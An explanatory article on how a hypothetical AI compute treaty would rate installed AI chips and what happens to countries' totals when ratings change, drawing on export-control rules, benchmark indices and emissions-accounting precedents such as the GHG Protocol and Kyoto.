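# What happens to AI chips already installed when a treaty changes how it rates them

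## What is a treaty rating for AI chips, and why would it change after the chips are installed?

An AI compute treaty would be an international agreement to limit the computing power countries use to train and run artificial intelligence. No such treaty is in force. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of the monitoring hardware such a treaty would need, Ansari (2026) found that the international proposals "remain at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Several drafts exist, though. Because countries own different chips, any draft that limits chips by their computing power has to convert them into one unit, and a conversion that suits this year's chips may suit the next generation badly. When the parties update the conversion, a country's official total can rise or fall even if its installed chips haven't changed.

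### Accelerators and the units for counting them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying numbers and adding up the products, and an accelerator does many of these steps at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of comparison. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and Huawei in China makes the Ascend line.

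These chips differ so much in power that counting them is a poor measure of a side's computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from a research group that tracks the industry, puts one Google TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s. A treaty that allowed each side a million chips would therefore let a side with TPUv7s hold more than twice the computing power of a side with H100s. To avoid this, the parties have to give each chip model a rating, the number of treaty units each chip of that model counts for. The ratio between two models' ratings is their exchange rate, which is about 2.3 to 1 for the TPUv7 and the H100.

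US export controls supply the official measure that treaty drafters have borrowed. Total Processing Performance (TPP) is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula has a factor of two. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Only "dense" speed counts, meaning the speed a chip reaches without skipping over zeros. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is 989 times 16, or 15,824.

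The formula includes bit length because chips usually process shorter numbers faster. An H100 roughly doubles its speed when it goes from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, but the halved bit length cancels the gain, so its TPP is the same at both lengths. A chip that speeds up by more or less than that has a different TPP at each bit length, so a treaty has to specify which one counts.

Policy writers often prefer the H100-equivalent, a unit that is easier to picture. It equals one H100 on whatever measure the user chooses. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, or uses 16-bit speed if the chip has no 8-bit mode. The draft treaty described below uses 16-bit speed or TPP. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different numbers of H100-equivalents for the same chips.

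### Holdings, cap and headroom

With ratings in place, a party's holdings are a simple sum. For each chip model $i$, multiply the number of chips $n_i$ by the rating $r_i$, and add up the results:

$$H = \sum_i n_i r_i$$

The cap $C$ is the most that a party may hold in treaty units, and the party's headroom is $C - H$, where $H$ is its current holdings. Take a country with 100,000 H100s and 50,000 TPUv7s. At Epoch AI's exchange rate of 2.3 H100s per TPUv7, it holds 100,000 + 115,000 = 215,000 H100-equivalents, so a cap of 250,000 leaves headroom of 35,000. Suppose the parties later agree that a TPUv7 is worth 3 H100s. The country's holdings rise to 250,000, and it can no longer add any chips, even though it has received none since the last count.

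### The nearest texts to a national limit

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full article-by-article draft for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet. The draft prohibits training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$.

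The draft treaty uses chip ratings to define a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of chips, in one place or networked together, with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents (a combined TPP of 253,184) or more memory than 16 H100s. Every such cluster must be in a declared facility that the parties can monitor. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must provide a register of its clusters that lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, and their serial numbers where available. It must update the register at least every 90 days. For chips in these clusters, the register provides the inventory needed to apply the holdings formula, although the draft contains no national cap.

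The figure of 16 is based on training time. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so an unmonitored cluster could not practically produce a prohibited model. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. Under the draft, a technical body proposes changes to the definitions, and the leading states can veto them.

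The US government came close to setting national limits in rated units in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy advanced chips largely freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China, stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country received a total allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. At 15,824 TPP per H100, that is just under 50,000 H100s. The law firm Steptoe gave the round figure of 50,000 in its account of the rule. The bureau also set up a public dashboard, on its page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, to list each country's allocation beside the TPP licensed so far.

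The rule called this allocation a "cumulative maximum installed base", but it did not cap a country's total holdings. The bureau was to count only exports from January 2025 onward, so chips already in a country stayed outside the total. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count either. Companies that passed a security review got separate allocations, and by 2027 one such company could have had about 320,000 H100s in a single country, more than six times the country's own allocation. The supplier set the rule without the agreement of the countries concerned. The rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule and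 would not enforce it. The rule therefore provides a detailed design for national accounts in TPP but no experience of running them.

National limits are rare in the treaty literature too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists no limit on a country's total stock of chips. Four of the proposals concentrate on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four limit the size of a training run, with prohibitions starting anywhere from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. Three of those four also set thresholds for computing speed. One is the 16 H100s of the Scher draft, and the rest range from $10^{17}$ to $10^{20}$ operations per second, or very roughly 100 to 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. Two of the eight cap chip production, which would slow the growth of stocks without setting a level for any one country.

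A treaty with a national cap would therefore go further than these proposals. But ratings also matter under a cluster limit. Under the Scher draft, a cluster of 15 H100-equivalents can stay outside the declared facilities but one of 17 cannot, so a new rating can move a cluster across the limit, just as it can move a country across a national cap.

### Why a rating ages

A rating reduces a chip to one number. TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory, which for some jobs determines how much of that speed is usable. Scher and colleagues considered this and judged that memory matters less than operations per second. They may well be right about the training runs they want to prevent, but their judgement is based on how people use chips at present.

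US regulators have already stopped relying on speed alone. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its licensing policy for certain chips bound for China that have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, as saying, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology." If a treaty body also decided that speed alone was not enough, it would have to change its ratings, and some chips would be rated higher relative to others than before.

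Number formats can also cause a chip's rating to change. The Scher draft defines its unit by 16-bit speed, but the training-time estimate behind its 16-chip threshold assumes 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 has the same TPP in both formats, but a later chip optimized for very short numbers may not. The draft's definition of an AI chip may also cover hardware that wasn't designed for AI but can be effectively repurposed for it, so a chip that had no rating when a country bought it could receive one later.

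### Four changes that look alike in the accounts

A party's holdings rise when it buys chips and fall when it scraps them, though the rules differ on when a chip stops counting. The Diffusion rule stopped counting a chip once it was lost or had failed, while the Scher draft counts a broken chip as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. Besides buying and scrapping, four events can change a party's position, and each may appear on paper only as a change in headroom.

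A revision is a change in the agreed rating method or its values, with the chips themselves unchanged. US export law had one in October 2023. The controls of the year before had picked out restricted chips partly by their interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The new rule dropped that criterion and added performance density, which relates a chip's processing performance to its area, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. A chip with a slow interconnect could thus have been free of the controls one month and subject to them the next, with nothing about it altered. (The US test sorts chips into restricted and unrestricted and gives them no treaty units, but the effect on an existing model is of the same kind.)

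A correction fixes a declared count or specification that was wrong under the existing method. Suppose a party fills in its register from a sales brochure and enters the H100's speed with zero-skipping switched on, which is twice the dense figure. The register would then list each H100 at 31,648 TPP. The definition of TPP already excluded zero-skipping, so correcting the entry to 15,824 doesn't change any rule.

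A chip's rating can also change because someone alters the chip itself, either physically or through its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten found restrictions on operating speed or number formats in two of their eight proposals. If new firmware held an H100 to half its normal speed in every format, the same formula would give it a lower TPP of 7,912.

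Finally, the parties can raise or lower a limit without changing any chip's rating. Under the Diffusion rule, a country that gave the US government satisfactory security assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100 per cent, from 790 million to 1.58 billion TPP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls about threefold each year. To keep the same assurance, the cluster size that triggers monitoring would have to shrink at that pace, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and about 2 after two.

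If a country understated its chips and correcting the register puts it over the cap, it was already over the cap before anyone noticed. But a country put over the cap by a revised rating may have stayed under it until then, checking every purchase against the ratings in force at the time.

### What can happen to the chips already there

Negotiators have a handful of ways to treat the existing stock when they adopt a revision, and they can combine them.

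- Grandfathering lets chips installed before the revision keep their old rating or exemption. The Diffusion rule had a small clause in this spirit, under which shipments already on their way on 15 May 2025 could proceed on the old terms if they were complete by 16 June.
- A retroactive recount applies the new ratings to the whole installed stock, old chips included.
- Rebasing restates the cap in the new units so that it means what it meant before.
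- A transition period is the time between the adoption of a revision and the date by which holdings must comply with it. The Diffusion rule gave companies about four months before most of its requirements applied, and a year for a few of the conditions on data-centre operators.

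## How far can a revision move a country's total without one new chip?

The choice among these treatments matters only if a revision can change a country's total noticeably. Suppose two invented countries, X and Y, each have a cap of 1,000,000 units. X owns 200,000 H100s and 300,000 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Y owns 1,200,000 Ascend 910Cs from Huawei. At first the treaty rates a chip by its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, with the H100 as the unit. Some years later the parties decide that memory matters too, so they change the rating to the average of the chip's speed and its memory bandwidth, each divided by the H100's.

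| Stock | Number | Old rating | New rating | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: H100 | 200,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| X: B200 | 300,000 | 2.28 | 2.33 | 684,000 | 699,000 |
| X: all chips | 500,000 | | | 884,000 | 899,000 |
| Y: Ascend 910C | 1,200,000 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 948,000 | 1,044,000 |

The revision raises X's total by 1.7 per cent without anyone buying, scrapping or altering a chip, and X is still 101,000 units under the cap. Y's total rises by 10 per cent, which takes it from 52,000 units under the cap to 44,000 over.

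### Why Y moves and X hardly does

The averaged rating is only an illustration, but the chips are real. With $s$ for speed and $b$ for memory bandwidth, the new rating of chip model $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_i}{s_{\text{H100}}} + \frac{b_i}{b_{\text{H100}}}\right)$$

An H100 reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference list from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the B200 at 8 terabytes per second and 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. If speed halves each time the numbers double in length, the B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 2.28 times the H100's 989 trillion. For the 910C, the example assumes the figures usually quoted, 780 trillion operations and 3.2 terabytes per second. The bandwidth figure could be somewhat too high without changing the result, because at 780 trillion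 operations per second Y ends up over the cap as long as the 910C's bandwidth is above roughly 2.9 terabytes per second.

A chip gains from the new rating if it has more bandwidth relative to its speed than an H100. The H100 has about 3.4 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each trillion operations per second. The B200 has 3.6, which is nearly the same, while the 910C has 4.1. The rating of X's H100s can't change, because the H100 is the unit of measurement.

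The equal weights for speed and memory bandwidth were arbitrary, and whether Y exceeds its cap depends on them. If bandwidth had a weight of 25 per cent, Y would finish at about 996,000 units, just under the cap. At 30 per cent, it would finish at about 1,006,000. X stays under its cap at any weight, with about 916,000 units even at 100 per cent. Both delegations can calculate this before the meeting, so a seemingly technical argument over the weights would really be about whether Y ends up in breach.

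The choice of unit matters as well, which is less obvious. Suppose the treaty had used the 910C as its unit from the start. The same cap would then be about 1.27 million units, and Y's holdings would be 1.2 million by definition, before and after the revision. Averaging speed and bandwidth would instead lower X's holdings, from about 1.12 million to 1.04 million, and nobody would be over. In both versions Y's stock gains about 8 per cent relative to X's. With the H100 as the unit, most of that gain appears as a rise for Y, and with the 910C as the unit it appears as a fall for X. (The parties could also move the cap when they change the rating, but that is a separate decision.)

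### Adding memory to a treaty threshold

The two versions of the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues already contain an example of such a change, because they define the covered chip cluster differently. The version on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on extinction risk from superintelligence, considers only speed. Under that version, two eight-chip H100 servers in a building fall just outside the definition, and adding a third brings all three in. The November 2025 paper also has a memory test, with a threshold of 1,280 gigabytes.

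For most chips the second test changes little. The big exception is the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to fit under US export limits on speed. It has a TPP of only 2,368, about 15 per cent of an H100's, but 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80. It takes about 107 H20s to cross the line by speed but only 14 by memory, since 13 of them come to 1,248 gigabytes. The owner of 50 H20s would have no duties under the website's definition but would have to move them to a monitored facility under the paper's. Each H20 now counts as 1.2 H100s instead of 0.15, an increase by a factor of eight.

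Even the speed test differs slightly between the two versions. The website rounds the H100 up to 990 trillion operations per second, which puts the line at 253,440 TPP, while the paper's line is 253,184. A set of 107 H20s has 253,376 TPP, so it is over the paper's line but under the website's. The discrepancy is presumably unintended, but it shows that rounding the unit by a tenth of a per cent can decide whether a set of chips needs declaring. A treaty body could easily make such a change while tidying up a table.

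Counting memory would also require people keeping accounts to distinguish H200s from H100s, which they don't need to do under a speed rating. According to the US think tank IFP, both chips contain the same logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, so a speed rating gives them the same value. But the H100 has five stacks of memory beside that die, and the H200 has six, of a more advanced type. An H200 has 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so the averaged rating in the example would count it as 1.22 H100s. It takes ten H200s to cross the line under the Scher paper's memory test and seventeen under the speed test.

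Old records may not hold enough detail to make that split. Nvidia's financial reports combine H100 and H200 shipments, so when Epoch AI estimated how much memory bandwidth the industry had shipped, it had to model the changeover with a curve fitted to six public data points. That method is fine for research but much too rough for deciding whether a country is in breach. The register in the Scher draft would have enough detail, since it lists chips by type. If a register recorded only rated totals, the parties would have to inventory the old stock again before they could apply the new rating.

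If the parties used the paper's either-or test for their national caps, X would stay at 884,000, because its memory is equal to that of 875,000 H100s, a little below its total by speed. A 910C has 128 gigabytes by the usual figures, so Y's memory is equal to that of 1,920,000 H100s, which would put Y at nearly twice its cap. Under the averaged rating, Y was 4 per cent over. Both revisions could be described as "taking memory into account", but the either-or test differs from the averaged rating far more than the averaged rating differs from the original one.

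"Memory" also needs a definition. The usual figure is for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks that sit next to the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some designs don't use it. The chip company Groq builds memory into its processor, which has no HBM bandwidth but can move data at 150 terabytes per second. In the averaged rating, the memory term for such a chip would be zero if only HBM counted and about 22 H100s if all memory did, and negotiators would dispute either number.

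These effects may also grow with time. The Forum post cites an Epoch AI chart showing that the HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two series may not cover quite the same chips and years. But if bandwidth is growing faster than computing capacity, totals will jump further the longer parties wait to add memory to the rating.

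### Epoch AI's new index

The largest re-rating so far comes from Epoch AI, whose H100-equivalent compares chips by 8-bit speed. On 9 November 2026 it published a second measure, for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) added memory and communication between chips to the comparison, because either can limit a fast chip. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the hardware has to fetch the model's parameters and its record of the conversation so far from memory, and the arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives. Large models also don't fit on one chip, so the chips sharing a model must keep exchanging intermediate results.

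The index keeps the workload fixed and estimates how much of it each chip can handle. The workload is agentic, meaning that a model carries out a long task in many steps, such as writing and testing software, and its context grows as it goes. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a company's commentary on the new benchmarks, explains that serving more requests at once raises the total tokens per second from each chip but slows the answer to each user. Any such estimate has to handle this trade-off. Scores are in GB300-equivalents, named after a recent Nvidia chip.

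A GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s when rated by 8-bit speed and about 25 when rated by the index. Switching to the index would raise the total of a country with 100,000 GB300s from 250,000 H100-equivalents to about 2.5 million. If the treaty counted in GB300s, as Epoch AI does, that country's total would stay at 100,000, and every H100 would instead fall from 0.4 units to about 0.04. With either unit, chips with little memory and slow links lose value relative to the latest systems.

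The index also gives different scores to systems with the same generation of silicon, which is more awkward for treaty accounting. Nvidia sells its Blackwell Ultra chips in racks that closely connect 72 of them (the GB300 NVL72) and in servers that connect eight (the B300 HGX). Nexithon Technologies reports that the index gives the rack about 1.9 times the server's capacity per chip because it connects a larger group. Since the rating depends on the whole system, a register would have to record how the chips are connected as well as what they are. An owner who rebuilt a data centre around larger groups would raise its rated holdings without buying a chip, and from a distance that might be hard to distinguish from a revision. Y's total would depend heavily on how its chips are connected, since Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of the 910C.

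The index also changes how fast the world appears to be adding capacity. Li (2026), in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, combined it with chip sales data and found 4.6-fold growth, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit speed. Most of that growth came from new chips, so it isn't purely a re-rating. But suppose a treaty had set both measures at 100 at the start of the year and switched from 8-bit speed to the index at the end. The world total would have reached 260 before the switch and jumped to 460 overnight, a rise of 77 per cent.

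Whether treaty parties would want this index depends on what their cap is for. If they worry about how many AI agents a country can run at once, the index is a much better measure than peak speed. But the Scher draft is mainly about training, and an index built around serving coding agents is a poor guide to training capacity. A treaty could reasonably give the same stock of chips a separate rating for each purpose.

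Even careful measures of performance for the same purpose give different results. AA-AgentPerf, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding-agent sessions on a real system and finds the largest number of agents it can serve at once while meeting targets for response time and output speed. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reported 57.5 agents per chip on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200, a ratio of about 41. Because the H200 is better at this work than the H100, one would expect a ratio smaller than Epoch AI's 25, but it is much larger. Different workloads and service targets could explain this. For a country near its cap, the choice of test would matter more than any purchase it was likely to make.

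Some changes of method have much smaller effects. Epoch AI also scores AI models (the software, not the chips) on a scale where the top score in November 2026 was 174. It recently replaced the statistical method behind those scores, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that stronger models moved by only about one point on average. The new method handled much the same evidence better, whereas the chip index added properties the old measure had ignored. A treaty body could use that difference as a rough guide to which proposals need a close look at the installed stock, though a one-point shift would still matter to someone half a point under a limit.

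### Ratings that move with software

A chip's memory size and peak speed are fixed when it is made, but its measured performance can change later because it also depends on the software that schedules the work.

In a small but well-documented case from August 2026, a software update changed how two AI chips ranked. *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares AMD's MI355X with Nvidia's B200 running a popular Chinese model on AgentX, a test that replays real coding sessions. Until 21 August, the AMD chip matched the B200 on performance per dollar when the B200 ran vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Then Nvidia and a company called Inferact improved vLLM, and the B200 moved ahead within a week. A treaty wouldn't use performance per dollar as it stands, because it includes prices.

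The result of the same comparison also depended on the software used. With SGLang, a rival open-source program, the B200 was already ahead before 21 August. The MI355X running ATOM, AMD's own software, beat the B200 running vLLM in end-to-end response time, but SemiAnalysis adds that most AI labs don't want to run ATOM in production. A treaty that rated chips by benchmark would have to specify whether to test them with the best software that exists, the most common, or whatever the owner runs.

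Other reported swings are much larger. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (November 2026) described serving software, written by the company's own AI system, that reached three times vLLM's peak throughput on unchanged B200s. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, from the venture capital firm Wing, reports that the MI355X went from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second per chip, a 19-fold gain, between February and May 2026 after three software changes. Both firms have a commercial interest in reporting such gains, and a gain this large probably reflects how bad the early software was as much as how good the later version is. If even a small part of such gains reached the treaty's accounts, they would far exceed the revision in the X and Y example. If the two countries' ratings came from a benchmark, and doubleAI's threefold gain applied to B200s but not to H100s, X's total would go from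 884,000 units to 2,252,000.

Measured performance also depends on the test conditions. Nexithon Technologies cites results from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking body, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. The system produced 48,929 tokens per second when handling 1,536 requests at once, while the same class of system produced 804 when handling five. Both measurements are correct. In another test, two companies attached shared storage to a server with eight B300s so it could reuse earlier work, and got 3.7 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time.

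### Is software drift a revision?

How far a revision moves a country's total depends on how the treaty defines its ratings. If it uses a table of benchmark scores fixed on a certain date, new software would not change the ratings until the parties adopted a new table, which would apply all the accumulated changes at once. If it refers to a live benchmark, the ratings would change whenever someone published better code, and each change would be a revision that nobody had proposed, announced or voted on.

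The live version looks unworkable. Y begins 52,000 units below the cap, so a 5.5 per cent improvement in the software for Ascend chips would put it over. That improvement might come from a company in Y trying to save electricity, or from volunteers in another country. If better software made the H100, the unit of measurement, 10 per cent faster, Y's holdings would instead fall to about 862,000 with no change to any chip in Y.

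Incentives would also be a problem. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which describes the wider project behind AgentX, warns that "static benchmarks quickly become obsolete" and that companies often submit software tuned for the test. Those companies want high scores, but a party close to its cap would want a low one, so it would have good reason to submit slow software and keep the fast version to itself. A tester can't easily prove that no faster version exists.

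A cap meant to limit what a country could do if it broke its promises should be based on what the hardware allows, because software can improve quickly and spread across a whole stock of chips without any new hardware, as the MI355X figures suggest. The drawback is that a rating that ignores software may credit a country with computing power it can't use. If Y's engineers get only half of what a 910C could do in principle, Y will object, with some justification, to a rating that counts the other half.

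Engineers can estimate that ceiling with roofline analysis. For a given task, they work out whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth will limit output, and how much output that limit allows. doubleAI did this for the B200 and found that its software came within about 10 per cent of the maximum with 64 to 256 agents running at once. The result covers only one model on one chip, but it suggests that the estimated ceiling is realistic. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends using such estimates alongside tests on real models, and treats each test as a snapshot of one model at one scale on one platform.

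So it is better to keep drift out of the rating. Measured results can still serve as evidence when someone proposes a revision, for example if they show that memory now limits most of the work the parties care about. If better software speeds up every chip by the same factor, the exchange rates between chips stay the same. Each unit does more, and a party that finds this alarming should ask for a lower cap.

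## What does emissions accounting do when its methods change?

Climate accountants have dealt with this problem for decades. A tonne of methane warms the planet far more than a tonne of carbon dioxide, so before adding the two together they multiply each gas by its global warming potential, which is the warming one tonne causes over a century relative to one tonne of carbon dioxide. The total is in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The multiplier serves the same purpose as the exchange rate between a TPUv7 and an H100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, put methane at 21 in 1995 and at 25 in 2007, and governments now use 28 in their reports under the Paris Agreement. If a country's cattle emitted the same amount of methane every year, that methane would count for a third more today than under the 1995 figure.

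### Restating the base year

Many companies that publish their emissions follow the Corporate Standard of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which the World Resources Institute runs with the business association WBCSD. The current edition dates from 2004, and the GHG Protocol's *Standard Development Plan* (2025) describes the work on a third.

Under the standard, a company picks a base year for which it has verifiable data and measures later years against it. It writes a policy on when it will recalculate that year's emissions. If a change could distort the comparison, the company estimates the effect on its base-year emissions and, if the effect is significant, replaces the old figure. It has to do this whether the change makes its record look better or worse. Its verifier checks that it followed its policy.

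Mergers, acquisitions and sales of businesses can trigger a recalculation because they move emissions from one company's accounts to another's without changing the amount that reaches the atmosphere. A new calculation method, a better emission factor (such as the emissions assumed per litre of fuel) or the discovery of a significant error can also trigger one. Ordinary growth and decline never do. If a company opens a factory, sells more cement or switches to a cleaner fuel, its emissions really have changed and the accounts should show it.

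The standard illustrates this with an invented company, Gamma, which emits 50 tonnes in its base year and 60 the next year as production rises. In the third year it buys a plant that emits 20 tonnes, bringing its total to 80. The plant emitted 15 tonnes in the base year under its previous owner, so Gamma raises its base-year figure to 65. Its emissions have therefore grown by 15 tonnes, rather than the 30 that the unadjusted figures show. Another invented company, Beta, sells a unit and appears to have cut its emissions from 75 tonnes to 60. Removing that unit from the base year as well lowers the starting figure to 50, so Beta's emissions have risen by 10 tonnes.

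A change of method works the same way, except that the company has to recalculate both the base year and the current year. Suppose a company emitted 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2,000 tonnes of methane in its base year, and now emits the same amount of carbon dioxide but only 1,500 tonnes of methane. Then methane's global warming potential is revised from 21 to 25.

| Methane counted at | Base year | Current year | Change |
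|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in both years | 112,000 | 101,500 | −9.4% |
| 25 in the current year only | 112,000 | 107,500 | −4.0% |
| 25 in both years | 120,000 | 107,500 | −10.4% |

The middle row mixes two units, which hides more than half of the company's progress. The last row is consistent but shows a larger cut than the first, because the company cut only methane, which now counts for more. If the company had promised a 10 per cent cut, it would have missed the target under the old value and met it under the new one. So a revision can change whether someone is in compliance even when the accountants make no mistakes.

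Old data are often missing. A company that has just bought a small firm may find that the firm kept no emissions records for the base year. When a new method needs data that a company doesn't have, the 2004 standard lets it estimate the earlier figures or acknowledge the change without recalculating. A company that doesn't recalculate should repeat the acknowledgement every year, so that new readers don't misread the trend.

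### How large does a change have to be?

Recalculation costs money, so companies recalculate only when a change reaches a significance threshold. The 2004 standard lets each company set its own threshold, as a number or a description in words, as long as it discloses its choice. It mentions one programme with a fixed threshold, the California Climate Action Registry, which used 10 per cent of base-year emissions and applied that to the total of all changes since the base year.

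The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses companies' climate targets, is stricter. Its current rule requires a company's threshold for recalculating to be 5 per cent or less (quoted in Hunt, Baybar and Leach, 2025, *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group*). In the methane example, the new value raises base-year emissions by 7.1 per cent, so the company would have to recalculate under the SBTi rule but not under the Californian one.

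The effect of a percentage threshold also depends on which total it applies to. Companies sort their emissions into scope 1 (from their own boilers, vehicles and processes), scope 2 (from the electricity and heat they buy) and scope 3 (from suppliers, customers and everyone else in the chain). Scope 3 is often by far the largest, so a change that moves scope 1 by 7 per cent may move the overall total by less than 1 per cent. WBCSD complained in a white paper that the SBTi rule didn't specify which total the 5 per cent referred to, and that companies were interpreting it differently. Under the consultation draft of SBTi's next version, companies recalculate when the combined effect of one or more events reaches 5 per cent in scope 1, scope 2 or any single category of scope 3. SBTi's *Technical Council Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the council reviewed the final draft in April.

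The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its own rule at the same time, and its working group publishes minutes that include the results of non-binding polls. Members disagreed early on about whether a threshold has to be a number. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the first poll, held that May, in which 13 members of the responsible subgroup voted. Six wanted to require a number, five wanted to require a threshold but accept one in words, and two preferred to leave the rule alone. In September the secretariat asked for an example of a threshold in words that would be rigorous enough to defend. According to GHG Protocol's *CS TWG Subgroup 1 Meeting 9* (2025), one member suggested recalculating after any significant acquisition or divestment, but this leaves "significant" undefined.

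Opinion then moved towards requiring a number. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) for March show a final count of 13 of 18 subgroup members in favour. In the full working group, 36 of 51 members agreed, 11 opposed and four abstained. Members were less willing to prescribe which number, and 38 of 50 supported including a figure in the standard only as a recommendation.

In June, 14 of 15 subgroup members backed a significance threshold of 5 per cent for scopes 1 and 2, according to that month's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026). For scope 3, ten of 16 chose 5 per cent and four chose 10 per cent. The subgroup also voted 14 to one to keep recommending that companies use the same warming potentials for the base year and the current year. One member had wanted to make recalculation mandatory whenever the IPCC updates its values, because the change can be large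 for a company that emits a lot of nitrous oxide. The secretariat replied that the significance threshold would trigger recalculation in such cases.

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) report that when the whole group considered 5 per cent as a recommended maximum in August, 24 of 35 members supported it, six opposed it and five abstained. The group's text was still a working draft. Some objections were about fairness, because 5 per cent of a large company's emissions can exceed another company's entire inventory. Others were about arithmetic. One member asked whether an acquisition that raises emissions and a sale that lowers them should cancel out before the threshold is applied, and the secretariat said that the subgroup hadn't considered it. Another asked about small changes that add up over several years. (Five successive increases of 2 per cent come to 10.4 per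 cent.) The existing standard covers such cumulative changes in principle, but the secretariat conceded that the draft might need to be clearer.

A member who opposed any prescribed number raised the most important objection for a treaty, which is that an error smaller than the threshold can still determine whether a company has met its target. Y's headroom under the old rating was about 5.5 per cent of its holdings, so a revision that changed its rated holdings by less than 5 per cent would leave it under the cap. But a treaty body that approved "insignificant" revisions without scrutiny could put a country with 2 per cent headroom in breach.

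### Kyoto fixed the allowance but not the inventory

A company that misses a voluntary target suffers some embarrassment. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries had legal limits, and the negotiators handled changes of method quite differently. In the United Nations (1997) text, each country's limit for 2008 to 2012 is its assigned amount:

$$A = 5 \times p \times E_{1990}$$

Here $E_{1990}$ is the country's emissions in 1990 (a few countries used other base years), $p$ is the percentage it agreed to, and five is the number of years in the commitment period. A country with 1990 emissions of 100 million tonnes and a commitment of 92 per cent could emit 460 million tonnes over the period.

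The negotiators expected the IPCC to revise the warming potentials, and Article 5.3 requires the parties to review them regularly. But a revised value applies only to commitment periods that the parties adopt after the revision. Methane therefore stayed at 21 until the first period ended in 2012, although the IPCC had published a value of 25 before that period began. For the second period, 2013 to 2020, the parties switched to the newer values. A marked-up text from the UN climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2012) shows the change, replacing the reference to the old decision on warming potentials with a reference to the new one. Countries thus knew which warming potentials would apply before they accepted their limits, and no revision could put a country over its limit in the middle of a period.

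Article 5.2 protected countries from changes in the agreed estimation methods in the same way, but the estimates themselves could still change. Each year countries submitted inventories for every year back to 1990, and their statisticians improved some of the figures, for example with a better survey of landfills or a more accurate emission factor for the local coal. These improvements were within the agreed methods, so countries didn't have to wait for the next period to make them.

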